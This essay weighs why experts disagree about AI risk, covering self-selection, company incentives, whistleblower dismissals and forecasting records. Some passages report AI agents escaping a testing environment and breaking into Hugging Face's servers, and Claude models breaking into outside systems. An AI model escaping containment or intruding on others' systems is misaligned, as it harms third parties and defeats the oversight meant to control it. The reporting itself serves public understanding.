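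People who worry about self-improving AI can have very different dangers in mind. At an event run by the safety non-profit FAR.AI in October 2026, Conitzer joined a group that tried to list the conditions for going ahead with self-improving AI safely. Some wanted better cybersecurity first, while others wanted a guarantee that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that they were imagining different outcomes.

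### Do specialists know the arguments better?

Field suggests that many sceptics are unfamiliar with safety research and might not reject it if they knew it. If differences in knowledge explain the disagreement, well-informed sceptics should be rare, and people should become more worried as they learn the arguments, even if they had no previous interest in the subject.

Field tested the first prediction by having each respondent read one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell on alignment, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is only weak evidence against the knowledge explanation, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, about 22 per text.

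A longer session seems to have had a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the views of 89 members of a Harvard audience before and after an hour-long event on the danger of superintelligence. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a short talk, and a physicist then put counterarguments to him. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates of the danger and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept the same estimate and two lowered it.

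Only the newcomers changed their estimates after the talk, as one would expect if the experts already knew the arguments. But a good speaker can persuade an audience whether or not he is right, and Soares, who gave the talk, was also one of the study's two authors. Prior knowledge also explains the estimates from before the talk less well. People who knew the subject should have arrived more worried than people who didn't, yet prior familiarity had no significant relationship with those estimates.

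Researchers may also change their minds after a conversation. Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about risks from advanced AI, and five or six months later about half of them reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, though not necessarily toward more worry. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, an analysis of the interviews, found that people who had already heard of AI safety were slightly more sympathetic to the arguments. It also found hints that lasting changes were more likely among people new to the subject.

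However, well-informed sceptics are not especially rare. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters debated for months, with rewards for persuading each other, and the superforecasters' estimates of AI risk remained much lower than the experts'. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Both groups had agreed to spend time discussing the arguments, so ignorance of them can't be the main reason for such a large gap.

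A randomised trial could properly measure how knowledge of the arguments affects worry. Researchers would recruit a few hundred ordinary machine-learning authors and pay a random half of them to spend, say, 20 hours studying the best arguments on both sides. A year later, they would compare how worried the two groups were. Because the groups were assigned at random, prior worry could not explain a difference. The course would have to include the strongest replies to the warnings, or the trial would only measure the effect of one-sided teaching.

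### Do worried people become specialists?

The gap could also arise without anyone changing their mind. For example, if 100 of 1,000 students are very worried about AI, half of those 100 might go into safety research, along with 2% of the other 900. Safety research would then have 68 people, of whom 50 (74%) are worried. Among the 932 who chose other work, 50 (about 5%) would be worried.

The 68 then learn what instrumental convergence means, and most of the 932 never do. In a survey taken at this point, people who know the term would be far more worried than people who don't, even though learning it changed nobody's opinion. The survey could look the same if all the students had instead started with the same views and the specialists had become worried through study. So even a strong correlation between familiarity and concern can't show which came first.

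People also select themselves out of the field. A student who enters it and finds the arguments weak will probably leave, so later surveys of specialists won't include her. One contributor to the discussion of the online essay *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compares surveys of company researchers who work on long-term AI with surveys of specialists in one branch of philosophy. In the philosophy of religion, a well-known example, most specialists believe in God and most other philosophers do not, but few people would treat the specialists' majority view as proof that God exists.

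There is some evidence of self-selection, though most of it is indirect. At the Harvard talk, the median estimate was around 50% before Soares spoke, and people who knew little about the subject were about as worried as those who knew a lot. They had all chosen to attend. People whom Field and colleagues interviewed also said that "deep believers" in AI tend to leave universities for the frontier labs. This would widen the gap between company researchers and academics even if nobody changed their mind after moving.

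A study that separates self-selection from learning would have to start before people specialise. It could ask several thousand new PhD students in machine learning for their estimates and ask them again every year for a decade, including those who enter safety research and later leave it. If future safety specialists gave 20% in their first year when their classmates gave 5%, self-selection would explain most of the gap. If they began at 5% and rose after they started work on safety, learning, or perhaps the influence of new colleagues, would be the better explanation. Asking today's specialists what they used to think would be cheaper, but people remember their old opinions badly.

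Self-selection would make the specialists' agreement weaker evidence for their views, but would not show that those views are wrong. Someone who became an earthquake engineer because she feared earthquakes may still be right about which buildings will fall.

### Do company researchers see more?

Company researchers can work with systems that outsiders have never used. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), a later article about the interviews, gives three explanations for the divide: experience of rapid progress inside the labs, self-selection and hype. One interviewee who had left a frontier company thought the largest difference was "first-person experience of how fast things have gone". If early access is the cause, company researchers should differ from academics mainly on what AI will soon be able to do, and the gap should shrink after each release.

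The interviews fit the first prediction, since the sharpest disagreement was about the path to automated research. A larger study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), found hardly any gap between the groups. Its panel of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists regularly answers questions about the future of AI. When the institute compared the groups in pairs on questions about AI progress, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected by chance alone.

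The panel may have been too broad to detect a difference specific to the labs. Only 20 of its 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chipmaker Nvidia, so the answers of the other 56 could have obscured it. The result still makes a large divide between industry as a whole and universities unlikely, at least on the pace of progress in 2025.

Access to unreleased systems can't explain why specialists outside the companies are so worried. MIRI does not train frontier models, but its staff gave far higher risk estimates than OpenAI's in Bensinger's survey. Seeing unreleased systems may convince people that AI is advancing quickly, but whether they expect catastrophe depends on other judgements.

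Outsiders can now check some of the evidence. Conitzer gave a publicly available AI system a single general instruction to train a language model from scratch, and it did. When he asked for improvements, it tried many, apparently with some success. The new model was far less capable than the system that made it. Conitzer points out that companies can run stronger systems with far more computing power, so an outsider's test shows only part of what their staff may be seeing.

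A company could help isolate the effect of access by cooperating in a survey just before a major release. Employees who had used the new model, employees who had not, and academics would all answer the same questions about future capabilities and the probability of catastrophe, then answer them again a few months after the release. If access matters, employees who had used the model should at first differ from colleagues who had not, and academics should move towards those employees' views after the release. If employees without access differed from academics just as much as employees with access did, self-selection or company culture would be more likely causes. Giving randomly chosen academics early access would be a stronger test, because they would have neither joined the company nor absorbed its culture.

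## Do AI company employees overstate or understate the danger?

Company researchers can see systems that outsiders can't, but their interests may influence what they choose to tell outsiders. An executive who is raising money may gain from describing AI as immensely powerful, dangers included, whereas an employee who voices the same fear may be risking her job. Employees therefore seem more likely to understate their fears than to exaggerate them, while executives' motives are harder to judge.

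### Are the warnings good for business?

Jacobin and other critics call the warnings a sales pitch. A system that could outwit all of humanity could presumably also write a company's software, so warning about the danger also advertises the product. Such warnings may appeal to investors even more than to customers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. That figure is hard to justify unless AI can do a large part of the work people do now.

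A call to slow down can also be good for business. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for pacing AI development in September, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day. Albergotti (2026) suggested a commercial reason in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, which is that spending billions on a race to build the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. Thompson (2026) wrote in *Frontier Overhangs* that the companies may be sincere, but that a slower pace would also give them time to close the gaps that open when models advance quickly.

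Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei believes what he writes. But he thinks Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since he is "not worried enough to delay going public".

The September calls did hurt AI companies, however. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026) reports that AI stocks fell that week and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety concerns would delay the company's share sale. If the calls were meant to excite investors, they seem to have failed, at least at first. They may not have helped politically either. A month later, Curi's *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026) reported that the leaders of AI companies were becoming a "monumental political liability".

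Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He wrote in November that it had recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic lost by the delay, or whether it also had technical reasons for it, so the delay is only modest evidence that he is sincere.

The marketing theory fits some warnings much worse than others. Evan Hubinger, for example, admitted that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, which is unlikely to reassure customers. The theory also doesn't explain why safety specialists at non-profits, who have no product to sell, gave higher estimates of the danger than OpenAI's staff did in Bensinger's survey.

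Drake Thomas answered the charge that such warnings are marketing by saying he would give up his equity for better odds of survival. That was easy to say, because nobody can hold him to it. His reply would be more convincing if he and others gave up shares in a way outsiders could verify, for instance by donating them before the company goes public.

### Would the rules burden smaller rivals?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Amodei conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September essay, that people had already accused Anthropic of this because it supported regulation. The accusation came up again on 30 November, when he outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, list what he wants Congress to consider: mandatory risk assessments,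 independent audits, outside evaluators working inside the labs, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". He wrote, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but thought the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

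A fixed cost stays the same however much a company sells. If audits and assessments cost every developer $20 million a year, a lab with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. A law requiring them could put the start-up out of business even though it applied equally to both companies.

Sacks's objection depends on whom the law covers. In June, Anthropic had proposed mandatory testing only for developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, according to Quartz (2026). The rules would also apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The start-up in the example would be exempt. If Congress applied the same thresholds to the November proposals, most of the objection would disappear, though a mid-sized rival just above them could still struggle. But VandeHei and Allen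 point out that safety advocates also worry about the small models that would be exempt, especially ones that anybody can download and modify.

Karpf also thinks the proposals favour Anthropic, because the government would require its rivals to do testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. But he and Sacks want nearly opposite remedies. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told the labs in September to slow down without asking for anything in return. Sacks wanted the threat of lawsuits over harmful products to discipline them, rather than government approval. Karpf wants tougher government enforcement. He expects that evaluators with desks at Anthropic will either want jobs there or be outmatched by its staff, and compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

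If large companies wanted regulation to hold back small ones, they should be lobbying for it. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accuses technology companies of having long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. His example counts against the capture theory, at least for OpenAI and those bills, but it also makes OpenAI's public calls for restraint less credible. A company that wants regulation might still oppose state laws because it hopes for a national one that suits it better.

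### Why employees might keep quiet

Employees of the labs have a lot of money to lose. Karpf has repeatedly seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and competitors have offered top engineers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Many employees also own shares, which could lose value if the public or the government took their warnings seriously.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for a conditional work stoppage, lists reasons why worried researchers might not take part. They could lose their income, damage their careers and reputations, or lose the right to stay in the country. Someone on a US H-1B work visa has 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. The proposal is about refusing to work, but an employee fired for speaking out would face the same problems.

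The proposal also warns that the danger isn't necessarily small just because the people who know the technology best keep building it. A frightened researcher may stay because she expects that resigning would change nothing. The companies are similarly reluctant to slow down alone, a situation Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations compares to a prisoner's dilemma.

Contracts can also keep employees quiet. Confidentiality agreements forbid them to reveal company information, and non-disparagement agreements forbid them to criticise the company. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) reports that the signatories said confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns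 about risk, and notes that they gave few details of what was wrong. They may have given few details because their contracts forbade it, or because they had no more to give.

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes the signatories as writing that "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They asked companies not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. In the full text, which VentureBeat published, they also asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and not to withhold critics' already earned financial benefits in retaliation. All the signatories who still worked at OpenAI remained anonymous.

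US senators noted in a letter to OpenAI that the company requires its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation, and asked whether it follows such policies itself. Senator Schatz's office published the letter.

There is some evidence that employees are more worried than their public statements suggest. VandeHei and Allen cite a November 2026 report by their colleague Madison Mills that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. Some want to stop training new ones. That goes well beyond the July open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories wanted the means to slow down later. "Many" is as vague here as it was in September, though Amodei has confirmed part of the report.

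### The OpenAI dismissals

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. About five weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact for the investigation; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on it; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

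OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI has not disclosed exactly what the three did, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the break-in.

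The three dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he added. Wang wrote that the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting work and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

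In a joint letter published on 8 October, the dismissed employees denied leaking concerns to The Information, a news site, about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They also denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. They worried that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or limiting outside auditors, and wrote that current employees were afraid to speak up.

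An outsider can't tell who is right, and both OpenAI and the three people it has publicly accused of misconduct have reputations to protect. The two accounts may overlap, since someone can break a rule about sensitive information while trying to tell an auditor something important about safety.

How the dismissals affect other employees depends less on who is right than on what those employees believe happened. If OpenAI had named the rule and described the breach, its staff would know what to avoid. Without that information, a cautious employee may stop talking to outside evaluators, even when her job allows it. The only direct evidence of such an effect comes from the three former employees. Dozens of people in the industry had publicly backed Jacob Coxon three weeks before the dismissals, so not everyone was afraid to speak at that point.

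### Company, executive or employee?

News reports often attribute a warning to "Anthropic" or "OpenAI" without making clear whether it came from the company, its chief executive or a member of staff. These speakers have different things to gain and lose.

| Speaker | Possible gains from a warning | Possible losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company, in an official document | Protection against claims that it hid a risk; influence over new rules | Customers and investors; the warning may become evidence in a lawsuit |
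| Executive | Attention from investors and politicians; a reputation for candour | A lower share price; political goodwill; pressure to act on the warning |
| Employee speaking personally | Publicity; respect from people who share the worry | Job, shares, visa and future work in the industry |

When a company sells shares to the public, investors can sue if it conceals a serious risk, so the offering documents will list every danger its lawyers can think of. A general warning in those documents is therefore weak evidence of what anyone at the company believes, even though official documents are the most carefully checked sources.

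Specific admissions are more useful, especially those that make the product look worse, such as Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude models had broken into outside systems. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. This announcement is more ambiguous, because it is both a warning and an impressive demonstration of what Claude can do.

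Executives can change what their companies do, so it is fair to compare their words with their decisions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". If OpenAI were still scaling at maximum speed a year later, his statement would be less believable. It would be unfair to judge a junior researcher this way, because they can't slow the company down.

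Employees who have resigned can no longer be fired, so they may speak more freely than those who stay. But they may still own shares, be bound by a confidentiality agreement, or want to work in the industry again.

### How much does a warning reveal about belief?

One way to weigh these motives is to ask how much more probable a statement is if the speaker believes it than if the speaker doesn't. This is the likelihood ratio:

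likelihood ratio = P(statement | speaker believes it) / P(statement | speaker does not believe it)

You can get the odds that the speaker holds the belief by multiplying the odds you gave before hearing the statement by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the statement is not evidence about what the speaker believes.

The numbers in the following examples are invented. In the first, 1,000 employees leave AI companies, and 200 of them believe there is a serious risk that AI will kill everyone. Ten of those 200 (5%) warn the public when they leave. Two of the other 800 (0.25%) give the same warning insincerely, because they want attention or have a grudge. The likelihood ratio is 20 (5% divided by 0.25%), and the chance that a given warning is sincere is 10 in 12, or 83%.

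Now imagine 1,000 executives who are raising money, of whom 200 again hold the belief. Talking about the danger makes a company sound important, so 60% of the believers and 40% of the others do it. That makes 120 sincere warnings and 320 insincere ones. Because believers are only 1.5 times as likely to warn as the others, a warning raises the chance that a given executive holds the belief from 20% to 27%.

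An executive's statement is stronger evidence if the executive gives something up by making it. Suppose that 15% of executives who believe in the danger announce that they are delaying a share sale because of safety concerns, as Altman did in September. Perhaps 3% of the others say the same, because the market is weak and safety sounds like a better reason. Believers are now five times as likely as the others to make the statement, and the chance that the executive is sincere rises to 56%.

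The method also shows that when even worried employees rarely give warnings, leaving silently is almost no evidence that someone thinks the danger is small. In the first example, 190 believers and 798 others leave silently, so believers make up 19% of the silent employees, compared with 20% of all who leave.

The results depend heavily on the share of unworried employees who issue warnings, which cynics and sympathisers disagree about. If that share were 2% instead of 0.25%, a departing employee's warning would have only a 38% chance of being sincere. Since Coxon's posts, anyone who leaves a lab knows how much attention a warning can bring, so later warnings are slightly weaker evidence of belief than his was.

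Karpf observes that readers who see Amodei as the good guy of AI will find his essay responsible, while readers who see him as a huckster will find more hucksterism in it. This is roughly what to expect when the ratio is close to 1, because the essay gives neither group much reason to change its mind about him.

### Sincere people can be wrong

If someone is sincere, you know what they believe, but the belief can still be false, as it was for the doctors who blamed stomach acid for ulcers. To judge whether it is true, you need a second ratio, which is the probability that the speaker would hold the belief if it were true divided by the probability that they would hold it if it were false.

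Suppose a reader starts with a 10% chance that the danger is serious. Suppose also that 60% of company researchers would believe it was serious if it were, and 40% would believe so even if it weren't, because worried people choose this work and spend their days with worried colleagues. A researcher is then only 1.5 times as likely to hold this belief if the danger is serious as if it isn't. Even certainty that one researcher sincerely held it would raise the reader's estimate only from 10% to about 14%.

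The second ratio is much higher when the speaker is in a position to know, as Hubinger is about whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Interests can also affect what people sincerely believe. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", that AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He may well be sincere, but these beliefs also allow him to keep running the company. An executive could therefore understate the danger without meaning to, even while critics accuse him of exaggerating it.

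A self-interested claim can still be true. Even if Sacks is right that Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic, the audits could be a good idea. Sacks's own profession, venture capital, tends to profit when start-ups face fewer rules, but that doesn't make him wrong about fixed costs. One of Amodei's two main reasons for slowing down was the break-in at Hugging Face, and anyone who distrusts Amodei can read METR's report on what the agents did.

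## How good are AI researchers at forecasting AI?

AI researchers have a mixed record at predicting AI. Respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey were about right, on average, about the next few years. In 2022, researchers expected AI to need between four and ten years to manage several tasks that ChatGPT could do within months. In 2023, they gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics by 2050, and an AI model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. This record is better evidence of how well they judge the speed of AI progress than of how well they estimate the risk of extinction, which nobody has had a chance to practise.

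### When expert judgement deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters and nurses make good decisions under pressure, agreed in 2009 on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough that the same signs tend to come before the same outcomes, and the expert needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Anaesthetists meet both conditions, because patients respond to drugs in similar ways and the effect of a dose shows within minutes. Professional stock pickers meet neither very well, but may feel just as confident.

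Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, were more accurate than most of them. Specialists did little better on their own subjects than well-read people from other fields. Tetlock later found that a small minority, known as superforecasters, do forecast consistently well. According to METR, a superforecaster must have finished in the top 2% of a tournament funded by US intelligence or been highly accurate on a public forecasting site. Even superforecasters have mostly been tested on questions with answers a few months away.

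Grace and colleagues, citing Tetlock, warn that the people they surveyed are experts in AI, not in forecasting. A researcher who trains a vision model finds out within days whether her idea worked, but she has to wait until 2040 to check her guess about what AI in general will be able to do then.

Extinction fails both conditions. It has never happened to humanity, so there is no pattern to learn, and nobody would survive to learn from a correct prediction. Survival provides only very weak feedback. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 above 10%, so he gives survival a chance of about 90%, while someone who sees no danger gives it about 100%. If humanity survives those ten years, a reader who started out thinking the two equally likely to be right would still give Hubinger a 47% chance (0.9 ÷ 1.9), only three percentage points lower than before.

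### Milestones that came early, and some that came late

AI Impacts asks researchers when AI will be able to do each of several dozen tasks. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could manage it within a year if it chose to. In 2023, Scott Alexander graded the forecasts from the 2016 and 2022 surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The table shows some of them, with the year by which the median respondent gave each task an even chance of being feasible.

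| Task | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | When AI did it, as of 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players at StarCraft | 2020 | 2025 | Not yet |
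| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not yet |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | mid-2021 | 2027 | Not yet |

The forecasts of the 352 researchers who answered the 2016 survey look impressive. By Alexander's count, they predicted six tasks too early and six too late, and only one result, on Angry Birds, fell outside their 90% range. The 2022 respondents did much worse. Nine tasks came earlier than they expected, eight of those outside their 90% range, and none came later.

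The 2022 respondents even gave future dates for things AI had already done. The AI Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the respondents expected that to take until 2027. They may have assumed that nobody would ask about a task AI could already do. Alexander doubts this explains much, because they did no better on the five tasks that ChatGPT mastered about three months after the survey closed. Some may also not have known about Pluribus, since AI is a broad field and someone who works on robot arms may not follow poker.

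Alexander suspects that many respondents picked a number of years that sounded reasonable, such as a few for an easy task and 50 for a very hard one, rather than making a real forecast. If so, they would give about the same number whenever someone asked, and their 2016 answers would look more accurate than their 2022 answers. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical date slipped by three years, roughly halfway between the six-year slip this habit would produce and the lack of change expected from a real forecast.

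The count of nine early and none late is a little unfair, however. Alexander graded the 2022 answers after only about a year, before any of the forecast dates had arrived, so no task could yet be late. The same is true of any forecast for 2050 checked in 2026.

Researchers sometimes overestimate AI's progress too. In 2016 they expected it to master Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult, by 2020, but it still hadn't by 2023. Respondents in October 2023 again expected the game to be among the first tasks AI would master. Alexander found that the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to master tasks was almost unrelated to the order in which it did (a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2). So researchers misjudged which tasks are hard for AI, as well as how fast it was improving. AI could write and program sooner than they expected, but physical work and some games took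 longer.

In 2023, AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected 33 of 39 tasks to be feasible within ten years. The six they thought would take longer included wiring a new house (2040), researching and writing a good machine-learning paper (2042), proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals (2045) and solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics (2050). There is no sign yet of a robot that can wire a house unaided, which is consistent with the 2040 forecast.

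For one of the nearer tasks, downloading and fine-tuning an open-source language model from a one-sentence instruction, respondents gave AI at least an even chance of success by 2028. In Conitzer's experiment, a public AI system trained a language model from scratch after a single general instruction, which suggests that AI reached this milestone early.

### The Riemann hypothesis, 24 years ahead of schedule

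The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. AI Impacts asked when AI, given a list of long-standing problems like these, would be able to "solve one without more input from humans". About 250 people answered, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance within 27 years.

It took about three. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed it.

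A strict judge might still refuse to count this proof, because the survey asked about AI working alone and Alpöge and Claude solved the problem together. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the work, starting with an easier setting and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

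In other respects the survey's criteria were easier to meet. Solving any problem on the list was enough, and the task counted as feasible as soon as a lab could have done it within a year. OpenAI had also solved another Millennium problem, Navier-Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September, and it released 706 significant mathematical results at once in October. Even if the Riemann proof were rejected, a date near 2050 would be hard to defend.

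An even chance by 2050 leaves some chance of a much earlier date. Grace and colleagues don't report that chance for this task, but respondents gave a similar forecast for machines that outperform people at everything, with a 50% chance by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027. If the mathematics forecast had the same shape, respondents gave a bit less than a 10% chance of success by late 2026. Events with a 10% chance do happen, so this one result can't show that the forecasters were badly calibrated. It is stronger evidence when combined with the nine misses of 2022, but five of those came from a single product, so the nine aren't all independent errors.

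Other experts' forecasts were no better. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050. Williams also reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, even though Navier-Stokes had already been solved.

Some of the forecasting error may have come from misjudging mathematics rather than AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been sharing a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, for months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, the problem was much closer to being solved than almost anyone thought, even without Claude.

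### Forecasts one year ahead

Forecasts are better when the period is short and there is a trend to follow. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. Most of the forecasters had some professional or academic experience in AI, but usually no more than five years. They were far more worried than the AI Impacts respondents. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if machines come to outperform people at every task.

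| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Open-ended machine-learning problems (RE-Bench) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
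| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The first two forecasts were very close, even though the mathematics score rose twentyfold. Test scores meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions better than most things in AI do, because they tend to follow trends and labs publish new ones every few weeks. The forecasters did worse on AI's effects in the world. They expected about half the revenue that the companies earned, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure, and about three times as much public concern as there turned out to be. OpenAI also raised its rating from medium to high for the risk that its models help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The forecasters had given this only a 30% chance.

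Worried people's forecasts were too low on cybersecurity, computer use and revenue, and too high on software faults and public concern, so they didn't simply exaggerate everything about AI. Forecasters who expected machines to match people at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. We therefore can't tell from a good record over one year whose view of the next twenty years is right.

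### Superforecasters against experts

The Forecasting Research Institute organised the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, to compare experts with good forecasters on the largest risks. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and the institute rewarded them for accuracy and for writing explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

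By the end of the tournament, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to an AI-written summary on Longterm Wiki, a reference site. The two groups' views had hardly converged over four months, even though each side had a financial reason to listen to the other. People who disagree about next month's inflation rate can wait a month to see who is right, but the tournament's participants had no similar result to wait for, so each could hear the other's best argument and reasonably remain unmoved.

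The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also included some short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers, on subjects including nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI test scores. The organisers hoped to learn whether people who are accurate about the near future give different estimates of the long-term risks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

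AI progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the experts had on average assigned a 24.6% probability to the progress that actually took place, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. This is a fairly good reason to prefer the experts' forecasts of how quickly AI will improve.

It is a much weaker reason to prefer their 3%. Someone who tends to expect dramatic change will be right about AI's speed when AI moves fast, but the same tendency could lead her to overestimate the risk of disaster. The superforecasters' low figure has also lost some support, though. If they were confident partly because they thought very capable AI was a long way off, they should now be less confident.

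### Fast progress is not the same as danger

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study that separated the speed of AI progress from its consequences. They asked eight experts and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. They measured progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in how efficiently AI developers use it. Effective compute would have to grow as much in two years as it did between 2018 and 2024.

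The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked both groups to suppose that AI had become better than human researchers at month-long open-ended projects. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so most of the disagreement on this question disappeared once both groups imagined the same evidence.

The experts and superforecasters remained far apart on what would follow. The study asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within one year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they supposed that progress had sped up threefold or tenfold. The experts mostly thought that such a speed-up would mean artificial general intelligence, which would transform the world. The superforecasters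 doubted this because they expected physical limits to slow things down and people to intervene.

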